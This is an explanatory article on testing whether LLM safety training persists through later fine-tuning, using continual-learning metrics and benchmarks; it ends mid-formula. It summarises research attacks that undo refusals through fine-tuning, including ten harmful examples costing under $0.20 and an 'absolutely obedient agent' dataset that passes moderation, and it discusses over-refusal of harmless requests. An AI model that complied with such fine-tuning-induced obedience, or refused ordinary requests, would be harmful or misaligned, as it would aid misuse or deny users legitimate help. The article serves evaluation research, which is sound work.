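# Testing whether safety training survives later training: what continual-learning evaluation requires and where the forgetting analogy fails

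## Safety training, later training and catastrophic forgetting

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts these weights until the output on a set of examples improves. Safety training is the part of training that developers use to make the model refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful actions. Few models stay unchanged after safety training. The developer may fix faults or add abilities, a company may adapt the model to its own line of work, or a hobbyist may download it and train it at home. This later training can change how the model responds to harmful requests, even when nobody intended it to.

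In continual learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers train one network on several tasks in turn. Since the late 1980s, they have worked on the problem that a network often becomes much worse at an old task while it learns a new one. Some researchers now describe the weakening of safety training in the same terms. The comparison offers existing measurements and remedies, but its assumptions about what a task is and what it means to lose one may not hold for safety.

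### The stages of training

Each stage of training starts from the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes a typical chain. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, which gives it most of its knowledge and its command of language. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because some documents follow a question with an answer and others follow it with more questions. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text, in this case about 1.9 trillion tokens.

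Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, for which developers collect pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and a good response $y_i$ and adjust the weights $\theta$ to make those responses more probable. In symbols, they minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The sum runs over the examples in the current dataset and nothing else, a detail that matters a good deal further on.

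The next stage is training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains it, people compare responses and choose the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to favour responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse responses, without a reward model. The open model that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) examines went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then a further round of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule, such as a check of a mathematical answer, supplies the reward. In practice, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until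 the model meets their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Safety training uses the same methods with different examples. The prompts include harmful requests, and the target or preferred responses are refusals or careful answers. Most developers do this after pretraining, though *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) proposes starting earlier and teaching safety together with general reasoning. The ordinary procedure updates the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and it reserves no part of the network for safety. Safety training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. A higher refusal rate therefore does not always mean a better model.

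### Who trains a model afterwards, and how

The developer often does the later training. Tests of a nearly finished K2-Horizon model exposed gaps, including unfamiliar formats for software agents, and its developers ran a final round of supervised fine-tuning to close them. Any such round that follows safety training counts as later training, even though the same company runs it, perhaps in the same week.

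Customers of fine-tuning services also train models further. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them and hosts the result. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and describes a safety check on the finished model in 13 categories, from harassment to instructions for illicit acts. If too many responses in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. OpenAI is closing this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations new to fine-tuning could no longer start jobs from May 7, 2026, and remaining customers lose that option on January 6, 2027. Google still offers a service for open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* notes that customers may start from a model they have already tuned, so a model can go through several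 more stages of training after the original developer has released it.

Anyone who has downloaded a model with open weights can train it on any data without a provider, and nobody has to check the outcome. The same model is often available both as open weights and through a provider's fine-tuning service. When Thinking Machines released its model Inkling in July 2026, it published the full weights and also offered fine-tuning on its own service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

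Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory for a large model. The common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is a small number. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, full fine-tuning adjusts some 16.8 million numbers and LoRA about 65,500. $B$ starts at zero, so training sets out from exactly the original model. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

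*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets for instruction following and reasoning, but fell behind once the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. Although LoRA freezes the original weights $W_0$, it can still change how the model responds to harmful requests, because the model computes with the sum $W_0 + BA$, where $BA$ is the product of the added matrices. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original model, including its refusals.

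### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks when a network is trained on new ones. The standard illustration uses images of handwritten digits. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every image. Task A was to recognise the digits in these scrambled images. Task B used a different rearrangement, which made it equally hard but gave it a different solution. They trained a network on A until it did well, then trained it on B alone. The error on A rose steeply as soon as they switched tasks and kept rising as training on B continued.

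Catastrophic forgetting occurs because the training loss during task B includes only B's examples, so a weight change that helps with B lowers the loss even if it harms performance on A. If researchers mix examples of both tasks throughout training, the network can learn both without forgetting, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to protect performance on task A by pulling every weight toward its old value with equal strength. Performance on A held up much better, but the network could no longer learn task B properly. This is the simplest form of the stability–plasticity dilemma. Stability is how well a model keeps its earlier performance while training continues, and plasticity is how well it can still learn something new. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as a trade-off in which too much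 of either damages the other. A test that measures only old performance can reward a useless method, because a model that is never updated is perfectly stable but learns nothing.

The trade-off is less severe than the equal-pull experiment suggests. Elastic weight consolidation, the method Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, estimates how much each weight matters for A and holds the important ones more firmly. With it, their network learned B well while keeping A. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the large reduction in forgetting but found that the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

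### Weaker refusals after harmless training

To find out whether later training has weakened a model's refusals, researchers send it a fixed set of harmful requests before and after, and count. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of those requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. For a set $H$ of requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } H \text{ with a harmful answer}}{|H|}.$$

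Another language model usually judges which answers are harmful, because people take too long to read thousands of them. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the request, the answer and grading instructions, and it returned a score from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of requests with a score of 5, so it is an ASR with a strict threshold that excludes even answers scored 4. Rates from studies with different judges or thresholds are therefore hard to compare. A low rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero, and so does one too damaged to write a usable answer. Qi and colleagues suspected something like this damage when longer training did not always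 raise the rate.

The data used in later training matter as much as the measure. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful examples, while poisoned fine-tuning includes some examples of harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues tested the extreme case of poisoning by training only on harmful examples. Five passes over ten such examples, which cost under $0.20, raised the harmfulness rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%. The same recipe, which took five weight updates, raised the rate for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50.0%.

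Another of their datasets is hard to classify as either benign or poisoned. Its ten conversations were designed as an attack, but they contained no harmful content, and both OpenAI's moderation tool and the GPT-4 judge let them through. They taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open its answers with a promise to comply. After ten passes over the data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3%.

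The comparison with forgetting began with a result from datasets that were not designed to weaken safety. Qi and colleagues trained models for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, and on LLaVA-Instruct, which adds images. For Llama, they used the officially recommended settings. They kept the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) the same before and after training on each dataset, so that a difference in wording could not account for the change in safety.

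| Model | Later training on | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The rise is far smaller than after harmful examples, but it appears in every row. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it larger. It also varied by topic, with both models complying more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others.

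Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have catastrophically forgotten their safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might be in tension, so that training a model to be more helpful makes it less likely to refuse. Their experiments do not decide between these explanations. When they mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to about 20 to 22%, instead of 31.8%. In the digits example, mixing the tasks prevents forgetting altogether. The parallel is loose, however, because the added safety examples came from a separate public dataset, while the original model had gone through RLHF. Qi and colleagues gave this difference as the reason the repair was incomplete.

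Later work took up the forgetting explanation. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) develops it most fully, treating safety training as the first task and training on the customer's data as the second. Fine-tuning also weakens safety training in models released after 2023. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%.

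### Three questions inside one word

To say that a model has "forgotten" its safety training is to answer three questions at once, and each needs its own evidence.

Evaluators can determine whether later training has changed a model's behaviour by giving it the same requests before and after that training and having the same judge grade the responses. This works only if the test also detects over-refusal and broken output.

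A higher attack success rate (ASR) cannot show whether a network has lost what produced its refusals. It is equally consistent with a network that no longer recognises harmful requests and one that recognises them but answers anyway. With LoRA, for example, refusals may disappear even though every original weight is still stored unchanged.

"Forgetting" may not be the right name for the change. In the digit experiment, task B has no bearing on how the images of task A should be classified, so the damage to A is a side effect. If the researchers had instead reused A's images with swapped labels, the error on A, measured against the old labels, would also have risen, but the network would have learned what it was trained to do. Poisoned fine-tuning closely resembles the swapped labels. Benign fine-tuning is harder to classify. Nearly every example in Alpaca shows a request followed by compliance,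 so a model could learn from it to comply with requests in general, even though the dataset is not a collection of answers to harmful requests.

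## How forgetting, stability and plasticity are scored

To measure how later training changes a model's refusals, an evaluator has to run the same test at several points in the model's history. Continual-learning researchers record the results in a score matrix, a table with one row per checkpoint and one column per task or behaviour. Their usual scores for forgetting are simple arithmetic on this table. The table cannot be reconstructed from a single score, and the lost detail can matter a good deal for safety.

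### The score matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, complained that most earlier work reported only an average over all tasks. They proposed testing the model on every task after each stage of training, including the tasks it had not yet reached. Write $a_{k,j}$ for the score on task $j$ after training stage $k$. Three tasks give

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_{1,1} & a_{1,2} & a_{1,3} \\ a_{2,1} & a_{2,2} & a_{2,3} \\ a_{3,1} & a_{3,2} & a_{3,3} \end{pmatrix}.$$

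The diagonal holds the score on each task just after the model has trained on it. Scores on older tasks are below the diagonal, and scores on tasks still to come are above it. *Evaluating and Improving Continual Learning in Spoken Language Understanding* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the diagonal to measure plasticity, the lower triangle to measure stability and the upper triangle to measure generalisation to unseen tasks. A language model already has some ability on most tasks before any of these stages, so it is worth adding a row 0 for its starting scores. Further rows can record checkpoints within a stage.

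### Scores for what the model has kept

Average accuracy is the mean of the latest row, over the tasks trained so far:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}.$$

An average score combines stability and plasticity, so a model that learned a lot and lost half of it can score the same as one that learned less and kept all of it.

Backward transfer looks at stability. It compares each older task's present score with the score just after the model learned it:

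$$\mathrm{BWT}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(a_{k,j} - a_{j,j}\right).$$

A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that later training improved the older tasks.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, thought the score just after learning was the wrong starting point. Their forgetting measure subtracts the present score from the best past score:

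$$f_{j,k} = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}, \qquad F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} f_{j,k}.$$

In their illustration, accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Backward transfer is −0.2, the change from the first stage to the last. The forgetting measure is 0.3, because it counts the drop from the peak of 0.8 at the second stage. If accuracy on every task peaks right after that task's own stage, the two measures differ only in sign. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026), which proposes a way to train language models on successive tasks, reports only backward transfer to avoid this redundancy.

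### Scores for what the model has learned

Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{LA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{j,j}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks. Average accuracy follows from it and backward transfer, since the final row equals the diagonal plus whatever has changed since:

$$A_T = \mathrm{LA} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\mathrm{BWT}_T.$$

Intransigence, also from Chaudhry and colleagues, is the inability to learn something new. It is the shortfall against a reference model that trains on all the data up to that point together:

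$$I_k = a^*_k - a_{k,k},$$

where $a^*_k$ is the reference model's score on task $k$. They expected it to rise as forgetting falls, in line with the stability–plasticity dilemma.

Forward transfer asks whether earlier training helps with a task before the model has trained on it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as

$$\mathrm{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(a_{j-1,j} - b_j\right),$$

with $b_j$ the score of a randomly initialised network. A language model with random weights produces noise, so *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) uses the model before training, $a_{0,j}$, as the baseline. Other authors have changed more than the baseline. The 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues compares the score after training on task $j$ with that of a network trained on $j$ alone. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, compare the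 score before training on $j$ with that of a model trained on $j$ alone, which will nearly always give a negative number. A forward transfer figure means little until one has seen the formula behind it.

| Score | What it compares | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Nothing; it averages the latest row | Both, mixed | Higher |
| Backward transfer | Present score with score just after learning | Stability | Higher |
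| Forgetting measure | Best past score with present score | Stability | Lower |
| Learning accuracy | Nothing; it averages the diagonal | Plasticity | Higher |
| Intransigence | Joint training with score just after learning | Plasticity | Lower |
| Forward transfer | Score before training on a task with a baseline | Plasticity, or generalisation to unseen tasks | Higher |

Average accuracy was already common before 2017. The other scores in the table date from 2017 and 2018 and are still in everyday use. Chen and colleagues list average performance, forgetting rate, forward transfer and backward transfer as the four main metrics for language models. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a comparison of supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, treats the 2018 forgetting measure as standard practice. The study of small language models adds only an immediate adaptation gain, $a_{k,k}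 - a_{k-1,k}$, to check whether each stage taught the model anything.

### An example with safety, maths and code

Suppose a model goes through safety training, then training on maths, then training on code. All the numbers here are invented.

| Checkpoint | Refusal of harmful requests | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Before safety training | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| 1. After safety training | 98% | 28% | 25% |
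| 2. After maths | 60% | 70% | 31% |
| 3. After code | 75% | 64% | 55% |

Calculating intransigence requires figures that are not in the table. Suppose joint training on safety and maths reaches 74% in maths, and joint training on safety, maths and code reaches 58% in code.

| Score at checkpoint 3 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | (75 + 64 + 55) / 3 | 64.7% |
| Backward transfer | ((75 − 98) + (64 − 70)) / 2 | −14.5 points |
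| Forgetting measure | ((98 − 75) + (70 − 64)) / 2 | 14.5 points |
| Learning accuracy | (98 + 70 + 55) / 3 | 74.3% |
| Forward transfer | ((28 − 30) + (31 − 25)) / 2 | +2 points |
| Intransigence, maths | 74 − 70 | 4 points |
| Intransigence, code | 58 − 55 | 3 points |

The headline figure for forgetting is 14.5 points. For refusals alone it is 23, from 98% to 75%. Refusals had fallen further after the maths stage, by 38 points to 60%, but the second table doesn't show this. Neither stability formula uses the 60%, because backward transfer compares the final score with the one just after safety training, and the forgetting measure uses the best past score. If the developer had released the maths model while still working on code, users would have had a model that refused 60% of harmful requests.

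The obvious remedy is to compute the scores at every row. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, partly do this by averaging backward transfer over all stages instead of using only the last. In the example, that gives (−38 − 23 − 6) / 3, or −22.3 points. This average better reflects the middle of the run but still hides the worst drop. Taking the largest fall in one column from one row to the next gives 38 points.

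Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, report such a maximum for skills. They trained already-safe models on general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, in that order. With ordinary fine-tuning, backward transfer for one model, Qwen3, was −18.5 points. Its largest single fall was 32.5 points, in maths, when it trained on the medical questions. But for safety, their main results give only the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over checkpoints. For Llama-3.1 that was 44.2%, with a spread of 22.5 points, and they attribute the large spreads to differences between the stages. Readers can't tell from a mean and a spread which stage was most dangerous, or whether the final model was better or worse than the average.

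### A model that learns nothing forgets nothing

A safety-trained model that receives no further training has zero forgetting and zero backward transfer. No method can score better on forgetting unless later training improves performance on the old tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives* that a model with very low accuracy can also score well on forgetting, because it has little accuracy to lose.

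In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) trained networks on handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, one alphabet after another. With plain training, accuracy fell by only 1.02 points between learning an alphabet and the end of the run, compared with 13.76 points for the same kind of training on scrambled digits. But the networks had little accuracy to lose on the alphabets, because their learning accuracy was only 5.38%, against 69.18% on the digits. Riemer and colleagues tried up to 100 weight updates per example to make the network learn the characters, and no run ended above 5.5%.

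Their results also show the opposite problem, in which ranking methods by backward transfer puts a much weaker network first. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, GEM, had the best backward transfer on the alphabets, at +14.19 points. It had learned almost nothing at first (3.86%), then picked up a little more from stored examples and finished at 18.03%. Riemer and colleagues' own method gained only 6.11 points, but it started at 69.12% and finished at 75.23%.

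The amount of training has a similar effect. On rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's plain network had a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass over each task's data and −0.40 after five. Final accuracy fell much less, from 0.53 to 0.43. By the identity above, learning accuracy over the 20 tasks must have risen from about 0.61 to 0.81. The five-pass network forgot more partly because it had learned more. Similarly, a short, gentle fine-tuning run can appear to preserve safety because it has hardly changed the model.

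Wang, Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning*, offer a partial repair. Their relative forgetting counts the share of the best score that has gone:

$$f^{\mathrm{rel}}_{j,k} = \max_{i \le k}\left(1 - \frac{a_{k,j}}{a_{i,j}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} f^{\mathrm{rel}}_{j,T}.$$

In one hypothetical example, there are two learners, and the second always scores exactly half as much as the first. After five tasks, the forgetting measure is 12.5 points for the first and 6.25 for the second, although both have lost the same proportion of what they knew. Relative forgetting is 42% for both, so the weaker learner no longer appears to forget less just because its scores were lower to begin with.

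From this they derive a rule of thumb that final average accuracy is roughly at least $\mathrm{LA} \times (1 - \mathrm{RF})$. In the invented example, relative forgetting is 23.5% for refusals, 8.6% for maths and zero for code, which averages 10.7%. The rule gives a final average of at least 66.4%, but the true average is 64.7%. The rule fails here because refusal, the behaviour with the highest score, also lost the largest share of its score.

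Relative forgetting corrects only for scale, so a model left unchanged by later training still gets a perfect zero. The only way to guard against this is to report a score for the new skill next to the score for the old one. *New Insights for the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports average accuracy, forgetting and learning accuracy together, and its results show why all three are needed. Giving a standard replay method richer image features raised its forgetting on a set of small photographs from 5.16 to 8.78 points, but also raised its learning accuracy from 63.2% to 77.4% and its final accuracy from 61.3% to 69.3%. Choosing between the two versions on forgetting alone would have favored the less accurate one.

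Every report that safety was preserved should also show how well the model learned its new task. When Alssum and colleagues protected a model's safety training with elastic weight consolidation, it scored 8.5% on a coding task, less than half the 20.7% reached with ordinary fine-tuning. Even if that model still refuses harmful requests, it has failed to learn much of what the customer wanted. Testing one new skill may not be enough either. Another of their methods, Refresh Learning, kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 1% and scored 20.1% on code, almost level with ordinary fine-tuning, but it lost 8.1 points on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, which a test on code alone would have missed.

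### What the scores mean for refusals

These scores come mostly from work on image classifiers, for which higher accuracy is simply better. Applying any of them to safety takes more care.

The first adjustment is a matter of sign. A low ASR is good, so the best past score is the minimum, and forgetting becomes

$$f_k = \mathrm{ASR}_k - \min_{l<k}\mathrm{ASR}_l.$$

If every request that the example model fails to refuse gets a harmful answer, its ASR is 2%, then 40%, then 25%, and forgetting is again 23 points. The relative changes differ, however. The refusal rate has lost less than a quarter of its value, while harmful answers have become 12.5 times as common. Both descriptions are correct, so a study should give the raw rates. Relative forgetting also measures from zero, although the example model refused 20% of harmful requests before safety training. The persistence share accounts for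 that starting level.

A model can get an ASR of zero by refusing every request or by producing nonsense, so the ASR needs two more columns beside it. An over-refusal column gives the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, which detects blanket refusal. A coherence column detects nonsense, for example by giving the share of answers to harmless requests that a judge finds intelligible and on topic. It also helps to report the refusal rate and the ASR separately, because a request that the model did not refuse may have received a harmful answer, a harmless evasion or garbled text.

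Without these columns, damage to a model can raise its stability scores. Suppose maths training makes a model refuse everything. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rises from 98% to 100%, which counts as positive backward transfer. If training on code then restores the original behaviour and the 98% rate, the forgetting measure records a two-point loss, because it compares the new rate with the best past score, which came from the broken model. The problem arises in practice in Bach and colleagues' experiment, which puts general instructions first in its sequence to reduce excessive refusals. Some loss of refusals was therefore intended, but the listed measures are attack success, truthfulness and commonsense reasoning, and none of these can separate the refusals they wanted to remove from the ones they wanted to keep.

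Benchmark designers have taken up part of this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, trained chat models on eight tasks in sequence and kept safety out of the task average. They define a separate "Safety Delta", the mean change on $L$ safety datasets since before the sequence:

$$\Delta R^S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(R^S_{t,i} - R^S_{0,i}\right).$$

TRACE measures changes in general ability and instruction following with a separate delta for each. For safety, it used GPT-4 to compare answers from the original and retrained Llama-2 models to 178 requests concerning hateful speech. Most comparisons were ties, and the paper concluded that the training had left safety largely unaffected. This is weak evidence, because the requests cover only one kind of harm and a tie doesn't show how safe either answer was. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on school maths fell from 26.1%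 to 3.5%, so some of its abilities had clearly declined.

The same model also shows how averaging can hide large changes in individual abilities. Its General Ability Delta was only −2.58 points, but that figure combines losses of 22.6 points in maths and 10.1 in reasoning with gains of 9.8 in multilingual questions and 7.3 in reading comprehension. If such an average included refusals, a ten-point gain in code could cancel out a ten-point loss in safety. Safety therefore has to be reported separately, and a study that tests several kinds of harm has reason to report each kind separately too.

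### Joint training as a reference

Measuring intransigence requires a reference model trained on all the data at once. This is easy for the digit tasks, because each task is a fixed set of labelled images and a network can learn the pooled set from scratch. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treat such cumulative retraining as a kind of upper bound on what any sequential method could reach.

A language model's safety training does not use a fixed set of examples. In RLHF, the examples are the model's own responses, which change as the model is trained. Outside researchers often have neither the original preference data nor the reward model. Training a reference model from random weights would also mean repeating the pretraining. Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximation where training the reference model takes too much compute, and language models have at least two candidates. Researchers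 can take the checkpoint from before safety training and train it on a mix of safety, maths and code examples. Or they can start from the safety-trained checkpoint and mix safety examples into the later training, which takes less compute but is a form of replay.

Joint training does not always give the best score. In one comparison on *TRACE*, with 500 examples per task, separate copies of a Llama-2 model that each learned one task averaged 57.6. A single model trained on all eight tasks together reached 52.3, and one trained on them in sequence ended at 23.0. Any method's intransigence would therefore be 5.3 points higher on average when measured against the separate copies than against the joint model. Safety studies often avoid this choice by using ordinary fine-tuning, without any protection, as the reference for the new skill. This takes little compute and shows customers how much of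 the new skill they lose by adding the protection.

When safety is the first task, Chaudhry and colleagues' formula gives no useful measure of it, because the reference model has seen only that task and the shortfall is zero by construction. Comparing the final refusal rates of the joint and sequential models is more informative. In the digit experiment, joint training solves both tasks, so any gap comes from learning them in sequence. But safety examples teach refusal and ordinary instruction data teach compliance, so a joint model may have to compromise. Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction between alignment forgetting, in which a previously compliant behaviour degrades, and alignment conflict, in which two active norms are incompatible.

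To continue the invented example, suppose joint training on safety, maths and code produces a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests. The sequential model's refusal rate fell from 98% to 75%. Of those 23 points, 8 would have been lost even with all the data present throughout, and the other 15 are due to training in sequence. This split depends on the joint training mix, because a larger proportion of safety examples would probably raise the 90%.

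## What a continual-learning test must include

How much a network appears to forget depends partly on the test. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit experiment, elastic weight consolidation let a network learn a second task while retaining the first. On another sequence of tasks made from the same images, the method can do little better than no protection. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, used contrasts like this to argue that the field's usual experiments overstated how well some leading methods work. They proposed five desiderata for experiments and said that researchers should disclose any they do not meet. All five have counterparts in a test of whether safety training persists, though some are only rough.

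### Permuted MNIST and Split MNIST

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST, the sequence of tasks that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used, scrambles the pixels in these images. Split MNIST keeps the pixels in place and divides the digits into five tasks, so the network first learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on.

Researchers run Split MNIST in two versions. The multi-headed version gives each task its own pair of output units, called a head, and the tester reads only the head for the task being tested. Given an image of a 1, the network only has to choose between 0 and 1. In the single-headed version, the network chooses among all ten digits, and it may well answer 7 because it trained on sevens more recently.

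Farquhar and Gal compared two regularisation methods, which hold the weights near values that worked for earlier tasks, with a replay method. The regularisation methods were elastic weight consolidation and variational continual learning (VCL), which keeps a probability distribution for each weight and starts each task from the previous task's distribution. The replay method, variational generative replay (VGR), trains image generators on each task's digits and mixes the generated digits into later training. All three did well on the multi-headed version. On the single-headed version, the two regularisation methods classified only the most recent pair of digits correctly, while VGR averaged 96%.

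In a further variant, the networks trained with a shared output and only the test changed, ignoring every output except the two for the task being tested. All the methods succeeded again. The regularised networks could still tell a 0 from a 1, but only when the test excluded the other eight digits.

### The five desiderata

Farquhar and Gal illustrate their conditions with a Mars rover that meets new kinds of terrain and must still be able to drive on the old ones.

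1. Later inputs resemble earlier ones closely enough that the network sometimes mistakes them for old classes. New soil looks rather like old soil. Permuting the pixels is like rewiring the rover's sensors at random.
2. All tasks share one output. The rover drives the same motors on every terrain.
3. The tester supplies no task labels. If the rover could always tell rock from dust, it could carry a separate model for each and might not need continual learning.
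4. The network gets no unconstrained retraining on old tasks. The rover would have to drive back to train on terrain it has left.
5. There are more than two tasks.

The evidence is clearest for the second and third conditions, since dropping either one was enough to hide the failure of the regularisation methods. These methods still did badly when Farquhar and Gal broke the fourth condition by cycling through all five tasks five times. They justify that condition on practical grounds, since a hospital, for instance, may have to delete old patient data.

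### Three settings for the same sequence

van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, sorted experiments by what the tester reveals about the task. In task-incremental learning, the tester says which task each image comes from. In domain-incremental learning there is no label, but every task has the same possible answers, so the network does not need to identify the task. In class-incremental learning the network must, in effect, work out the task as well as the answer. On Split MNIST, the three questions are "Is this a 0 or a 1?", "Is this the first or the second digit of its pair?" and "Which of the ten digits is this?"

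van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran the same methods in all three settings. These are their final accuracies on Split MNIST, averaged over the five tasks and 20 runs.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
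| Replay of 100 stored images per digit | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Joint training | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

On a sequence of five digit-classification tasks, plain training and elastic weight consolidation both score roughly 20%, the same as a network that is perfect on the last task and always wrong on the others. The failure also occurs on a sequence of small photographs in 100 classes, where elastic weight consolidation scored 76.3% with task labels but only 8.2% in the class-incremental setting, close to the 7.7% for plain training in that setting.

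Task labels also allow a trivial solution. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the available weights among five small networks, one for each pair of digits. Training on one pair could not overwrite what was learned from another, and this setup scored 99.6%, slightly above elastic weight consolidation.

A network with separate heads needs a task label to select the head, but a network with a single output can also receive the label, for example through its hidden layers. The second and third conditions therefore need separate checks.

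A shared output can also cause forgetting that has little to do with the learning method. *Towards a robust experimental framework and benchmark for lifelong language learning* (Hussain, Holla and colleagues, 2021) examined a sequence of five text-classification datasets that mixed topics with sentiment. A news article can be both political and negative, but the benchmark allowed only one correct label, so training on sentiment penalised the model for recognising politics. With separate output heads, average accuracy was 72.68%, close to the 73.7% from joint training. The paper concluded that almost all the forgetting in this benchmark seemed to come from its design.

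A chat model receives requests without labels and writes every answer in the same vocabulary, which looks like domain-incremental learning. But it also has to decide, for example, whether a question about poisons belongs with those it learned to refuse or those a later stage taught it to answer, which is closer to class-incremental learning. Van de Ven and colleagues allow for mixtures of settings, and this is probably one. Safety tests should avoid the task-incremental setting, which they can adopt unintentionally.

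### Later data close to sensitive topics

Farquhar and Gal support the first condition with a measurement. They trained a network on one task, started it on a second, and measured the entropy of its predictions over the possible digits, which is zero when one digit has all the probability. Entropy averaged 0.453 with permuted pixels and 0.003 with split digits. With split digits, the network was nearly certain that the new digits were old ones, whereas the permuted images resembled nothing it had trained on.

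Confident mistakes produce large weight changes. For the usual classification loss $L$, the gradient at output $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_k} = p_k - y_k,$$

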